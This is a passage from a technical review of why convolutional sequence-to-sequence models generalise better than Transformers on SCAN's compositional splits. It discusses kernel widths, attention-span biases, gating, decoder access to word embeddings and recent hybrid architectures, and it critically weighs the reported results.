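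On the random split, widening either the encoder or the decoder improved accuracy. The trend on add-jump was the same but less regular, with the narrowest pair of widths doing worst and the widest pair best. On around-right, the widest encoder was also best, but the best decoder had a width of 1.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni found an effect in the same direction on add-jump with a five-layer ConvS2S, testing kernel widths up to 8. Besides accuracy, they measured description length, the amount of information needed to convey the test outputs to a model that keeps learning from the outputs it has already received. Outputs that the model expects add little to the length, so a short description means that the rule comes naturally to the model. They compared SCAN's real rules with a rule under which every command containing "jump" produces a single JUMP. The lengths are in thousands of nats, a unit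 of information similar to the bit.

| Kernel width | Add-jump accuracy | Length under SCAN's rules | Length under the single-JUMP rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 3.5 | 19.0 |
| 5 | 26% | 2.0 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 36% | 1.8 | 24.3 |

The wider models tend more towards composition by both measures. A kernel of width 8 covers nearly all of SCAN's longest command, which has nine words. The width-8 model is therefore the most like a Transformer in its span, but its add-jump score is the furthest from the Transformer's.

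Phrase length may be part of the reason. A window of width 5 centred on "around" covers all of "jump around right thrice", while a window of width 3 needs a second layer to do so. A layer that covers the whole phrase could learn a template such as "X around right thrice", where X is any verb. Phrase length in the input doesn't explain why width 8 beat width 5, but the decoder might, since its phrases are much longer.

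Neither experiment separates the effect of each layer's window from the effect of the whole stack's reach. With five layers of width 3, the vector for the first word of a nine-word command gets no information from the last three words, so the narrow model may receive too little of the command. A cleaner experiment would compare twelve layers of width 3 with six of width 5, since both cover 25 positions. Wider kernels also have more weights, which could help for reasons unrelated to distance.

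### Why a narrow decoder might help on around-right

The decoder of width 1 scored higher on around-right than ConvS2S ever did on add-jump. Dessì and Baroni's main search tried no width below 3, so its 56.7% on around-right understates what ConvS2S can do on that split. The narrow decoder's score surprised them, because "around" produces long outputs and a wide window should help the decoder keep count. They offer no explanation, but they noticed that narrow and wide decoders make different errors. Narrow decoders tended to skip part of the output, for example turning right three times instead of four for "jump around right". Wide decoders were more likely to substitute an action, such as a left turn for a right one.

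The substitutions suggest that the decoder may be learning a regularity in the around-right training data, where a turn that alternates with an action four times within a single "around" phrase is always to the left. A decoder can pick up this regularity if it sees several past actions, but not if it sees only the latest one. This would fit the prediction by Bastings and colleagues that weaker decoders generalise better on SCAN as long as they have attention.

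Their own results with recurrent networks follow a similar pattern. Removing the connections that feed outputs back into the decoder helped on the "turn left" split, where the action is familiar from other commands, and hurt on add-jump. When training included eight combined commands with "jump", the network without these connections did better on add-jump too, scoring 99.0% against 88.0% for the intact network. A short view of past outputs therefore seems to help when the network has already produced the actions in combination. In the original add-jump split, the only one where ConvS2S clearly leads, training never combines "jump" with other words.

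### Local composition on PCFG SET

Hupkes and colleagues tested directly whether models compose locally. They first give a trained model a whole instruction and record its output. They then make it work through the same instruction from the innermost function outwards, putting its own answer in place of each piece. For "echo append C , prepend B , A", the steps are:

- "prepend B , A" gives A B
- "append C , A B" gives C A B
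- "echo C A B" gives C A B B

A model that composes locally should reach the same output by both routes. The score is the share of instructions for which the two outputs match, whether or not they are correct.

Hupkes and colleagues tested how often a model gives the same output when it processes an instruction whole as when it works through it one step at a time. ConvS2S scored 0.59, the Transformer 0.54 and the LSTM 0.46. They had expected ConvS2S to score highest because its operations are local, and it did, although the Transformer was more accurate on PCFG SET overall. But ConvS2S's two outputs still differed on 41% of instructions, so having local layers doesn't guarantee that a model composes locally.

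Better tolerance of long strings, rather than locality, could by itself explain ConvS2S's small lead of five points. Hupkes and colleagues examined 300 examples in which a model made a mistake in the step-by-step version. Most often, the model had failed to apply a function to a string of more than five characters, the longest that any function received directly in training. A model might solve "reverse echo A B C D E" but fail on "reverse A B C D E E", which has the same answer. In a follow-up on longer strings, the Transformer got nothing right beyond nine characters, while ConvS2S still gave some correct answers at 12 or 13.

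Local processing can also hurt performance, as it seems to on the function reverse, which is much harder for ConvS2S than for the Transformer. Hupkes and colleagues compared functions by putting each one in front of the same complex inputs, so the instructions differed only in their first word. On strings of six characters, one more than in training, ConvS2S's accuracy on reverse dropped almost to zero in all three runs, although the Transformer and ConvS2S extrapolated about equally well on nearly every other function.

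The obstacle seems to be the local order that convolutions encode, as Hupkes and colleagues suggest. Distance is a less likely cause, because ConvS2S did much better on swap, which exchanges the two ends of a string. SCAN requires little reordering of this kind, since "after" exchanges two phrases but keeps the actions within each in order. A bias towards local order therefore hurts ConvS2S less on SCAN than on PCFG SET.

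Stacking local layers doesn't give ConvS2S a general preference for nested structure. Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained models to output the middle symbol of four nine-symbol strings, such as aaaabaaaa, then tested them on shorter and longer strings. Because the middle symbol of a nine-symbol string is also the fifth, the training data fit either rule. All 100 ConvS2S runs output the fifth symbol, whereas 69% of Transformer runs consistently chose the middle one and none consistently chose the fifth. These models had only one layer, which is too few to build units out of smaller units. But with three layers, 70% of ConvS2S runs still followed the fifth-symbol rule and none followed the middle-symbol rule.

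### A weaker claim about neighbouring words

The width experiments support the claim that ConvS2S does better on add-jump when each layer of its encoder combines a phrase-sized group of neighbours, but they provide no evidence that excluding distant words helps.

Convolution alone doesn't give a Transformer the advantage of convolutional sequence models. Chaabouni and colleagues replaced self-attention with convolution in a Transformer that already had a gate. Average accuracy on add-jump rose from 17.2% to 25.7%, but the second figure has a standard error of 20.4 points. On around-right, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 38.4%.

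*Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types* (2026) makes a much stronger claim for locality. It offers a proof that a network with softmax attention over the whole input cannot, except for special parameter values, process two segments of that input independently. Every attention weight is positive, so each segment always has some influence on the other. The paper presents this as a structural reason for Transformers' trouble with SCAN. But ConvS2S also has softmax attention over the whole command, in its decoder, so the theorem appears to apply to both models and can't explain the gap between them. The theorem also doesn't rule out a Transformer coming close to independence by making the unwanted weights very small.

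Transformers do seem to learn to process phrases partly independently of their context. *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (2022) compares the vectors a Transformer computes for a phrase in its sentence with those it computes when the rest of the sentence is masked. It uses the differences to find the tree of phrases that best matches the model's computation. On two of three data sets, how closely the model matched such a tree predicted its performance on novel configurations better than its ordinary test accuracy did.

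*Physics of Language Models* (2025) adds local processing to Transformers that use RoPE, a relative position encoding. It does this with Canon layers, which mix each token with its neighbours. The layers add 0.5% more parameters, and on synthetic tasks they let models reason through two to four times as many steps. In one test, the plain Transformer had almost no success with four-step problems, while the version with Canon layers solved more than half of the eight-step ones. The models with Canon layers kept self-attention and its global reach, so the gain came from better access to neighbours and not from a shorter reach.

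These tasks differ from SCAN because the eight-step problems were no deeper than those in training. A follow-up, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), used Canon layers with a kernel width of 4 in much larger models. It suggests that these layers take over work that attention otherwise does through RoPE, such as locating nearby tokens. But the large models also used a reduced form of RoPE, and the experiments don't separate the effects of the two changes.

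## What happens when a Transformer's attention span is limited or learned

Canon layers leave a Transformer's global reach intact, so adding them doesn't test whether that reach hurts performance on add-jump. A more direct test is to make a standard Transformer more like ConvS2S piece by piece and see which changes raise the score. Chaabouni and colleagues did this in 2021 for two features of ConvS2S, the limited window of its convolutions and its gates.

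### A bias on the attention score

A Transformer can keep self-attention and still have a limited span if its attention scores depend on distance. Chaabouni and colleagues add one term to the score:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · uⱼ) / √d + bᵢⱼ

The query qᵢ, key uⱼ and dimension d are the same as in ordinary self-attention. The bias bᵢⱼ depends only on the distance and direction from token i to token j. The softmax exponentiates every score, so adding b to a score multiplies that token's weight by eᵇ before it rescales the weights to sum to 1.

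Suppose the word "and" in "jump around left twice and run opposite right thrice" gives all nine words the same score on content. Without a bias, each word gets a weight of 1/9, or 0.11. If the bias b is minus infinity for words more than two places away, four words drop out and the other five get 0.20 each. If b is 3 for the word just before "and" and 0 for the rest, that word gets a weight of 0.72 and the other eight get 0.04 each.

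### Four changes to the Transformer

The smallest change leaves the scores alone and puts a gate on the output of self-attention. In the standard model, each layer adds this output to the old vectors and then normalises the sum. Chaabouni and colleagues first multiply the output by a learned number between 0 and 1:

h (new) = norm(h + σ(β) · attention(h)), with σ(β) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

Each layer has a single β, so this gate is much coarser than the one in ConvS2S, which has a separate value for every component of every vector. For SCAN, β started at −1, which lets through about 27% of the attention output. In preliminary runs, the encoder's β values usually ended between −2 and −0.5 (12% to 38%), so the trained encoders mixed information between words rather weakly. The decoder's final values were between 0.2 and 4.5 (55% to 99%) and increased from layer to layer, so its upper layers used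 almost all of their attention output.

The other three changes concern how far a layer reaches:

- Convolution in place of self-attention. This is the most drastic change, and it leaves the model with fewer parameters.
- A fixed span. The bias is 0 up to a distance c and minus infinity beyond it, so a token ignores everything more than c places away. The layer has the same reach as a convolution of kernel width 2c + 1, but still chooses its weights by content.
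- A learned bias. The model learns a separate b for each distance from −c to +c, in each head of each layer, and all greater distances share the value at the nearest end. T5 uses a similar bias. With eight heads, four layers and c = 6, this adds 13 × 8 × 4 = 416 parameters to the encoder.

The learned bias lets a head favour nearby words, ignore them, or attend mostly to distant ones, depending on what reduces the training loss, but it does not limit the head's attention span.

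### Results on SCAN

Chaabouni and colleagues report all three changes to attention span in combination with the gate. Each figure is the best configuration's average over three seeds, followed by its standard error. The ConvS2S row repeats Dessì and Baroni's scores for comparison.

| Model | Add-jump | Around-right |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | 3.4 ± 2.0 | 97.6 ± 1.5 |
| With gate | 17.2 ± 5.8 | 85.2 ± 10.0 |
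| With gate and convolution | 25.7 ± 20.4 | 38.4 ± 7.8 |
| With gate and fixed span | 33.6 ± 9.5 | 97.6 ± 1.3 |
| With gate and learned bias | 43.0 ± 9.5 | 92.6 ± 2.8 |
| ConvS2S | 69.2 ± 3.7 | 56.7 ± 4.6 |

All of the modified models score at least 99.8% on the random split. On the length split, the best hybrid scores about 10%, the same as the standard Transformer.

Chaabouni and colleagues give no scores for changing the attention span without the gate. They say only that such changes brought no improvement over the standard Transformer in preliminary experiments. This is the most important result for the locality hypothesis, because it means that limiting a Transformer's span is not enough to make it pass add-jump. The gate alone adds about 14 points, and changing the span seems to help only when the gate is present.

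Without the missing row, we also can't judge the size of this interaction. A preliminary experiment may have covered few settings, and Chaabouni and colleagues found that even their reported models varied a great deal. A complete comparison would run the same search on Transformers with only the span limit, only the gate, both, and neither.

They conclude that a limited span is a useful inductive bias for the kind of generalisation that SCAN tests. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the combined changes help. The learned-bias model beats the standard Transformer by 40 points, about four times the standard error of the difference. But the fixed span beats the gate alone by only 16 points, with a standard error of 11, and the learned bias beats the fixed span by 9 points, with a standard error of 13. Three seeds are too few to rank these models. The model with the highest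 average also has no limit on its span, and its learned bias also acts as a relative position encoding, so any gain from it could come from better information about position.

The fixed-span result is also hard to interpret because Chaabouni and colleagues searched spans of 2, 4 and 6 but don't report which did best. A span of 6 would hardly limit the encoder. The longest SCAN command has nine words, so it would only prevent attention between words seven or eight places apart. Even with a span of 2, information from the ninth word can reach the first through the four layers that all the fixed-span models had. The limit matters more in the decoder, which outputs up to 48 actions, because four layers with a span of 2 can look back over only eight earlier actions.

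### Seeds that succeed and seeds that fail

Training the same design with the same settings can produce very different models. Three runs of the Transformer with convolution averaged 25.7%, with a standard error of 20.4 points. That is possible only if one run scored at least about 65% and neither of the others scored much above 11%, so one run almost matched ConvS2S and the other two mostly failed.

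The learned-bias model is steadier, but its best run reached about 60%, so the other two runs averaged about 35%. These architectures seem to make models more likely, but not certain, to learn the compositional rule. ConvS2S also varies, but less, and its average is 26 points above the best hybrid's.

The remaining gap is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real. It could come from differences that the hybrids do not remove, such as the optimiser and the finer gates of ConvS2S.

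### Why convolution hurts on around-right

Replacing self-attention with convolution gives the Transformer results similar to those of ConvS2S, with a possible gain on add-jump and a large loss on around-right. The fixed-span model also has a limited window but loses nothing on around-right, so the limited window alone can't explain the loss.

Unlike the convolutional version, fixed-span attention still sets its weights by content, so it can weight "right" differently from "left". This flexibility might make it easier to treat "around right" like "around left", as the around-right split requires. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the convolutional version also has fewer parameters, but it does show that a Transformer can have a local window without sharing ConvS2S's weakness.

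Another hybrid gives less reason for optimism about convolution. The Evolved Transformer came out of an automated search that started from the standard Transformer and looked for better designs on English–German translation. Its most notable change is the addition of wide convolutions to the early layers of the encoder and decoder, where ConvS2S would also do its most local processing. It keeps self-attention as well. Furrer and colleagues tested it on several SCAN splits:

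| SCAN split | Standard Transformer | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Add-jump | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Around-right | 53.3% | 30.2% |
| Opposite-right | 3.0% | 11.6% |
| Length | 0.0% | 19.8% |

The added convolutions don't help on add-jump. Performance on around-right drops, as it does in the other hybrid, but the standard deviation is 28 points, so the drop could easily be chance. Furrer and colleagues call the large gain on length surprising and don't explain it.

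Differences in tuning between the two studies may explain part of the gap between 25.7% and 0.6%. Still, the Evolved Transformer's result shows that convolutions near a Transformer's input do not guarantee that it will use a new verb compositionally.

### What the learned biases look like

Chaabouni and colleagues examined the model from their best learned-bias run, which scored about 60% on add-jump. For each head, they applied a softmax to the biases alone to see how much weight the biases gave each distance. If the biases favored no distance, the weights would be equal.

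Chaabouni and colleagues list 14 of the 64 encoder and decoder heads as concentrating strongly on particular distances, six in the encoder and eight in the decoder. These heads mostly favour positions inside the span. Other heads lean towards distant positions, and the researchers suggest that being able to attend beyond the span may be why the learned bias did better than the fixed span.

The heads that focus on fixed distances act like convolutions, which also select by offset. The model had both types of processing available and learned to use both. But this is one model, chosen because it scored well, and there is no comparable picture of the runs that scored poorly. If those runs also have such heads, the heads don't explain the better score.

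### Does the gain carry over to translation?

SCAN is artificial, and a design that suits it may do worse on other tasks. Chaabouni and colleagues therefore tested their models on machine translation using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how much a translation's word sequences overlap with those of a reference translation.

The experiments began with German to English, which has plentiful training data, and then moved to English paired with Nepali and with Sinhala, where training data are scarce and all scores are low. The last experiment used a new test, built from European Parliament proceedings, that requires the model to combine nouns and adjectives in ways that do not appear in the training data.

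French puts some adjectives before the noun and others after it, and the new test uses this difference. "New response" is "nouvelle réponse", but "specific response" is "réponse spécifique". Chaabouni and colleagues picked eight nouns and filtered the training data so that each appeared with only one adjective. "Response", for example, appeared only with "specific", while "new" appeared with many other nouns. The model then has to translate sentences containing "new response". There are about 1.5 million training pairs and 659 test sentences.

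The score is the share of translations that contain both the right noun and the right adjective. It doesn't measure word order, because the models always got the order right when they produced both words. When they made mistakes, they dropped the adjective or replaced it with a synonym that fits the order seen in training. One standard Transformer translated "good solution" as "solution adéquate" instead of "bonne solution", since "solution" had always come before its adjective in training.

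| Test | Standard Transformer | Gate | Gate and convolution | Gate and fixed span | Gate and learned bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English (BLEU) | 34.64 | 34.28 | 33.44 | 34.32 | 34.66 |
| Nepali to English (BLEU) | 7.94 | 7.58 | 7.59 | 7.44 | 8.40 |
| English to Nepali (BLEU) | 4.43 | 4.36 | 4.63 | 4.12 | 5.01 |
| French noun and adjective | 64% | 70% | 67% | 68% | 73% |

With plentiful data, the changes that help on add-jump don't improve translation. The learned-bias model ties with the standard Transformer on German, and the others do slightly worse. With scarce data, the learned-bias model beats the standard Transformer in all four directions tested, with relative gains from 3.6% (Sinhala to English) to 13.1% (English to Nepali). The fixed-span model does worse than the standard Transformer in all four. A hard limit on attention span therefore seems a poor choice for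 real sentences, even though the fixed span was one of the better designs on SCAN.

The low-resource gains are small in absolute terms, at most 0.6 BLEU points. The settings search for the learned-bias model also covered the gates' starting values and three spans, for up to 54 combinations, compared with two for the standard Transformer. Chaabouni and colleagues describe a separate test set for the final scores, but they label both results tables with the name of the set they used to choose settings. If that label is right, some of the gain could come from the larger search.

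The French test gives the clearest sign of transfer. The learned-bias model improves from 64% to 73%, with standard errors of about one point. It gets right 43.3% of the cases that the best standard Transformer gets wrong, while that Transformer gets right 21.5% of the cases that the learned-bias model gets wrong. All four modified models beat the standard one, but only the learned-bias model's improvement is statistically significant. The gate alone provides six of the nine points, so the French result is at least as much evidence for the gate as for the change in attention span.

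Chaabouni and colleagues acknowledge that the score counts a model as wrong even when it chooses a good synonym in the correct order. Ordinary BLEU on the same sentences rises only from 40.86 to 41.43.

### Learned spans in language models

Learned attention spans predate these experiments. In *Adaptive Attention Span in Transformers*, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) gave each attention head a learned span to reduce the computation needed to process long inputs, not to improve composition.

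Each head has a number z, and the model multiplies the exponentiated score of a token x places back by

m(x) = min(max((R + z − x) / R, 0), 1)

with R = 32. If z is 100, tokens up to 100 places back keep their full weight, a token 116 places back keeps half, and anything 132 or more places back gets none. Since multiplying by m is the same as adding ln m to the score, this is another case of the biased score. The mask can only fall with distance, however, so a head can't learn to prefer one particular distance, as it can with the learned bias of Chaabouni and colleagues.

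The slope in the mask makes the span z trainable, because a small change in z changes the output slightly. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also add a penalty to the loss that grows with z, so a head lengthens its span only if doing so improves prediction enough to outweigh the penalty.

A 12-layer Transformer trained to predict text one character at a time could look back 8,192 characters, but its average attention span was 314. It scored 1.11 bits per character (lower is better), compared with 1.18 for an earlier 12-layer Transformer with a fixed span of 512. In a version limited to 4,096 characters, the lowest five layers all learned the shortest possible span, while a few heads in the upper layers reached back several thousand characters.

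This pattern resembles a convolutional network, with local processing first and wider reach later, and it emerged without a built-in window. But the penalty pushes every span down, so a short span may mean only that the benefit of long reach in that layer didn't outweigh the penalty. The minimum of 32 characters is also fairly long, since SCAN's phrase "jump around right thrice" has only 24. And Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that accuracy kept improving as they raised the limit, so the long reach in the upper layers was useful.

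*Asymmetric Attention Heads* (Zhao, 2026) assigns each head a window of 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, using a controller that groups heads by their recent behaviour. Several versions predicted held-out text better than full attention. But fixed and random assignments were competitive with adaptive ones, so the gain may come from having some short windows rather than from choosing them adaptively. The main comparison also used only one seed.

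*A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* (2026) varies how many previous tokens each attention layer of a small language model can attend to. The loss on held-out text is 2.49 with no previous tokens and 1.57 with one per layer, the largest improvement in the series. Attending to the immediately preceding token therefore accounts for a large part of what attention contributes, at least for ordinary prediction.

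### Hybrids from 2025 and 2026

The newest hybrids all add local mixing to full self-attention. Canon layers add a weighted sum of the current and three preceding vectors to each vector:

hₜ (new) = hₜ + w₀ ⊙ hₜ + w₁ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ hₜ₋₃

The symbol ⊙ means that each component has its own weight. These layers can go before or inside attention, or before or inside the feed-forward sublayer. In the synthetic tasks of the 2025 *Physics of Language Models*, even a random, untrained average of neighbouring vectors helped a great deal. This suggests that the benefit comes mainly from the direct connection between neighbours and less from what the model learns to do with it.

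The 2026 *Physics of Language Models* tested Canon layers in ordinary language models, using eight matched pairs of Transformers with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, each trained on one or two trillion tokens. The layers helped in every pair. At 8 billion parameters, they raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 60.6% to 62.4%, and the model with Canon layers reached the plain model's final score with about 28% fewer training tokens. In earlier runs on 100 billion tokens, differences between seeds had obscured this gain. Small comparisons of architectures can therefore miss real effects, including SCAN comparisons that use only three seeds.

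Retrieval improved most. In one test, the model reads five people's birth years mixed with unrelated text and must give one of the years. With 4,000 tokens of unrelated text, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 39.8% to 93.1%. The reduced form of RoPE in these models may account for part of the improvement.

The same study included a simple test of composition. The prompt lists three people's birth years, matches each person with someone else born in the same year, and asks for the birth year of one of the second three. The model has to combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step. Guessing scores 33%. The 8-billion-parameter Transformers scored about 50%, and only when the prompt had no unrelated text. All the smaller models stayed near chance, with or without Canon layers. Better local mixing therefore didn't teach the smaller models to combine two stated facts, although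 a larger model might learn to.

Convolution can also act on attention scores instead of on word vectors. Golovneva, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Token Attention*, start from the problem of finding a sentence that mentions both "Alice" and "rabbit". Each standard attention score compares one query with one key, so a single query would have to encode both names. Their method replaces each score with a learned weighted sum of the scores around it:

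sᵢⱼ (new) = Σₐ Σ_b θₐ,_b · sᵢ₋ₐ,ⱼ₋_b

Here a runs over the current and earlier queries, b runs over neighbouring keys, and θ is the set of learned weights. If one query matches "Alice" and the next matches "rabbit", the sum is high where the two matches are close together.

Golovneva and colleagues first tested the convolution on a toy task. The input lists up to 50 blocks of random letters, followed by two question letters, and the model has to copy the block that contains both. With blocks of five letters, a standard Transformer got 51.6% of the answers wrong on average, and its error rate varied widely between runs. With the convolution, the model got 0.1% wrong.

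In a language model with 880 million parameters, the change improved text prediction slightly and retrieval more. Accuracy at finding six facts hidden in 2,000 tokens rose from 44.7% to 63.0%. Many of the learned weights had almost no effect, while some strengthened attention wherever a run of queries matched a run of keys. The method doesn't yet work with the fast attention software that large models depend on.

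A third design changes the filter according to the word. Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers*, point to the phrases "the old can opener" and "the old can swim". The first three words are the same, but they group differently depending on the fourth. A standard convolution applies the same weights to both phrases. In a dynamic convolution, the current token generates the weights:

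yₜ = Σₖ wₖ(xₜ) ⊙ xₜ₋ₖ

It falls between convolution and attention because its weights depend on the current word but not on the words being weighted. This distinction is relevant to the around-right result, where a convolution with fixed weights did badly and fixed-span attention did well.

Sieberling and colleagues compared fixed and dynamic convolutions on a recall task with keys of one, two or three tokens, where a marker gives the length of the key. One key can be the ending of another, so no fixed filter separates them all. Dynamic convolutions did better than fixed ones at a given model size, and both did better than a plain Transformer. On a related recall task with keys and values of variable length, the plain Transformer scored 0.298, the version with fixed convolutions 0.505 and the version with dynamic convolutions 0.726.

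They also trained language models of 150 million to 2 billion parameters. A plain Transformer would need about 1.33 times the computation to match a version with dynamic convolutions on its queries, keys and values, and 1.60 times to match one with them after every linear layer. Training is about 8% slower with the first version and 22% to 25% slower with the second.

All three designs improve recall, but the recall tests use the same kinds of examples as training, whereas SCAN's add-jump split withholds a whole class of combinations. Recent work on SCAN has mostly studied other questions. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (Wold, Charpentier and Simon, 2025) compares ConvS2S, a Transformer and a recurrent network on a modified SCAN, but does not include a hybrid of the first two. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) reports that plain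 two-layer Transformers still fail add-jump. Training a small Transformer with Canon layers on that split, with and without the gate, would take a tiny fraction of the compute needed for an 8-billion-parameter language model, and it would separate the benefit of better access to neighbours from that of a shorter reach.

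## The case for gates and for direct access to the input words

When Chaabouni and colleagues limited a Transformer's attention span, its add-jump score improved only if they also added a gate. This suggests that some of ConvS2S's advantage may come from features other than how far each layer reaches. Its gates control how much information from surrounding words enters each word's vector. Its decoder attention returns the embeddings of the command's words as well as the encoder's outputs for them. Either feature could keep "jump" recognisable in a command unlike any in training.

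### Gated linear units

A ConvS2S layer computes twice as many numbers as it passes on. For vectors of length d, the convolution turns its window of k vectors into 2d numbers and splits them into two halves, A and B. The gated linear unit then combines the halves:

g([A, B]) = A ⊙ σ(B), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A is a proposed change to the word's vector, and σ(B) holds the gates, one for each component. The layer adds the gated change to the old vector. In this example the vector has two components:

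| Component | Old value | Proposed change (A) | B | Gate σ(B) | Change after the gate | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.98 | 1.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −3.0 | −4.0 | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.95 |

The first component changes by almost the full proposed amount. The second stays close to its old value, but without a gate it would have fallen to −2. ConvS2S then multiplies every new value by √0.5, which keeps the vectors from growing from layer to layer.

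Chaabouni and colleagues describe the convolutional model's gates as controlling the balance between a word's existing vector and the output of the convolution. They think a model needs this kind of control to build compositional representations. In "jump twice", for example, a layer could keep the vector components that identify the verb and change those that record the repetition. The gate they added to the Transformer is too coarse for this because it has only one value per layer.

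Gates make this kind of protection possible but don't guarantee it. The gate values depend on the words in the window, and no training window contains "jump" next to another word. The gates will treat "jump" like "run" only if the two words already have similar embeddings.

The gated linear unit comes from Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, who wanted deep convolutional networks to train well. Training adjusts the lower layers using gradients, which pass down through all the layers above and can shrink on the way. The gradient of a gated linear unit has two parts:

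∇[A ⊙ σ(B)] = σ(B) ⊙ ∇A + A ⊙ σ′(B) ⊙ ∇B

When a gate is open, σ(B) is close to 1 and the first part passes through almost unchanged. An older design also squashes A with a tanh function, which shrinks the gradient again at every layer.

Dauphin and colleagues measured the benefit in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between. On a data set of almost a billion words, a convolutional network with no gates or other non-linearity had a perplexity of 115. Multiplying A by B without the σ function lowered it to 61, and the full gate lowered it by about 20 more. The test text resembles the training data, so these gains show that gates help a network learn, but not whether they help it generalise to novel compositions.

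The evidence on composition is limited. Chaabouni and colleagues' coarse gate modestly improved the Transformer's accuracy on add-jump and may have lowered it on around-right. Dessì and Baroni varied many settings of ConvS2S but kept the gates in every version.

Gates have also helped Transformers on other compositional tasks. *The Neural Data Router* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) added a copy gate, which lets a position keep its old vector instead of updating it, and also changed the attention mechanism. With both changes, the model scored 100% on a task that requires applying a chain of arbitrary lookup tables to a value, when tested on longer inputs than it had trained on. That test is closer to SCAN's length split, on which ConvS2S fails despite its gates.

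### What the decoder gets back from the command

Each decoder layer of ConvS2S computes its own attention over the command. At output step i, the layer forms a query dᵢ from its current vector and the embedding of the previous action. It then compares the query with the encoder's output zⱼ for each word j:

aᵢⱼ = exp(dᵢ · zⱼ) / Σₘ exp(dᵢ · zₘ)

cᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (zⱼ + eⱼ)

The vector eⱼ is the embedding of word j before the encoder applies any convolution. The layer adds cᵢ to its own vector and passes the result upwards.

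The Transformer's decoder also attends from every layer, but the corresponding sum is

cᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V zⱼ

where V is a learned matrix. Here both the weights and the values come from the encoder's output, and there is no eⱼ.

Suppose that, for the first action of "jump twice", the decoder puts a weight of 0.9 on "jump" and 0.1 on "twice". A Transformer's decoder then receives mostly the encoder output z for "jump", which the encoder has already mixed with "twice". Training contains no such mixture, so the decoder may not turn it into JUMP. The ConvS2S decoder receives the same kind of mixture plus 0.9 times the embedding of "jump", which is the same vector it received when it learned to output JUMP for the command "jump".

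The residual connections in the Transformer's encoder carry some of the embedding upwards. ConvS2S has these connections too, but it scales the sum by √0.5 at each layer, which shrinks the copy of the embedding to an eighth of its original size after six layers. Adding eⱼ restores the embedding at full strength, however deep the encoder is.

Direct access to the embedding solves only part of the problem. To retrieve "jump", the decoder must give it a high weight, and the weights still depend on the unfamiliar z. The embedding also includes the word's absolute position. In training, "jump" appears only as the first word of a command, so its embedding in "walk and jump" is a new sum of familiar word and position vectors.

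Gehring and colleagues say that adding eⱼ helped because it gives information about one specific word, while zⱼ can summarise a large context. But they don't report scores with and without it. Nobody seems to have published a SCAN experiment that removes eⱼ from ConvS2S, and Chaabouni and colleagues did not try adding it to the Transformer. The link between eⱼ and the add-jump score is therefore an inference from how the two decoders work and from experiments on other models.

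### Attention from fewer decoder layers

Dessì and Baroni did test another part of the attention mechanism. They suspected that ConvS2S might generalise well because each decoder layer can focus on a different part of the command. To check, they took the configuration that did best across their three main splits and kept attention in only some of its six decoder layers. The reduced versions ranged from attention in the bottom layer alone to attention in the top layer alone, and they trained each version with five seeds.

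Accuracy on the random split barely changed. On add-jump and around-right it fell sharply for most reduced versions, but on each split one matched the full model. This suggests that attention in all six layers is not strictly necessary, but the matches could be luck, because scores on these splits vary by several points between seeds and Dessì and Baroni compared several reduced versions.

Composition seems to depend on repeated attention more than ordinary translation does. When Gehring and colleagues ran a similar test on English–German translation, their five-layer decoder scored 21.63 BLEU with attention in all layers, 21.26 with attention in only the first layer, and 20.24 with attention in only the last.

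Neither experiment can explain why ConvS2S beats the Transformer on add-jump, because the Transformer also attends from every decoder layer. The experiments also don't isolate the embedding term, because removing attention from a layer removes both eⱼ and zⱼ.

### Models that keep a word apart from its context

Two models from 2019 take the idea behind eⱼ much further. They use context only to choose an input word, and they produce each action from that word alone. This design suits SCAN because each action comes from a single word, such as JUMP from "jump" and RTURN from "right".

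*Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (Russin, Jo and colleagues, 2019) describes a model called Syntactic Attention, which gives each word two vectors. The semantic vector depends only on the word itself. The syntactic vector comes from an LSTM's states at the neighbouring words, so it mainly describes the word's surroundings. "Jump" in "jump twice" can therefore get nearly the same syntactic vector as "run" in "run twice". The syntactic vectors determine the attention weights, and the decoder predicts the next action from the weighted average of the semantic vectors.

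The published add-jump score of 91.0% is the median of 25 runs. The mean is lower, at 78.4%, because most runs were nearly perfect and a few failed badly. Dessì and Baroni report a mean of 69.2% for ConvS2S, so the fair comparison is between the two means, a lead of nine points with a standard error of about seven.

Russin and colleagues also ran two variants that bear on ConvS2S:

- They passed the semantic vectors through an LSTM of their own, so that each contained information about the other words. The mean fell to 42.3%.
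- They kept the semantic vectors free of context but let the decoder use the syntactic vectors as well when predicting an action. This version scored 88.7%.

The second variant is closer to ConvS2S, whose decoder also receives both a word's embedding and a contextual vector. Its results suggest that context does little harm as long as the decoder also has access to the word's embedding. But each variant had only five runs, and the first variant's scores had a standard deviation of 33 points.

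Li, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions*, reached 98.8% on add-jump with a similar model, CGPS. They split a command into the words it contains (X₁) and the way it arranges them (X₂), and split the output into the actions it contains (Y₁) and their order (Y₂). If the actions depend only on the words and the order depends only on the arrangement, then

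P(Y₁, Y₂ | X₁, X₂) = P(Y₁ | X₁) · P(Y₂ | X₂)

Training never pairs "jump" with "twice", but it provides evidence for each factor separately, and the product gives the answer for the pair.

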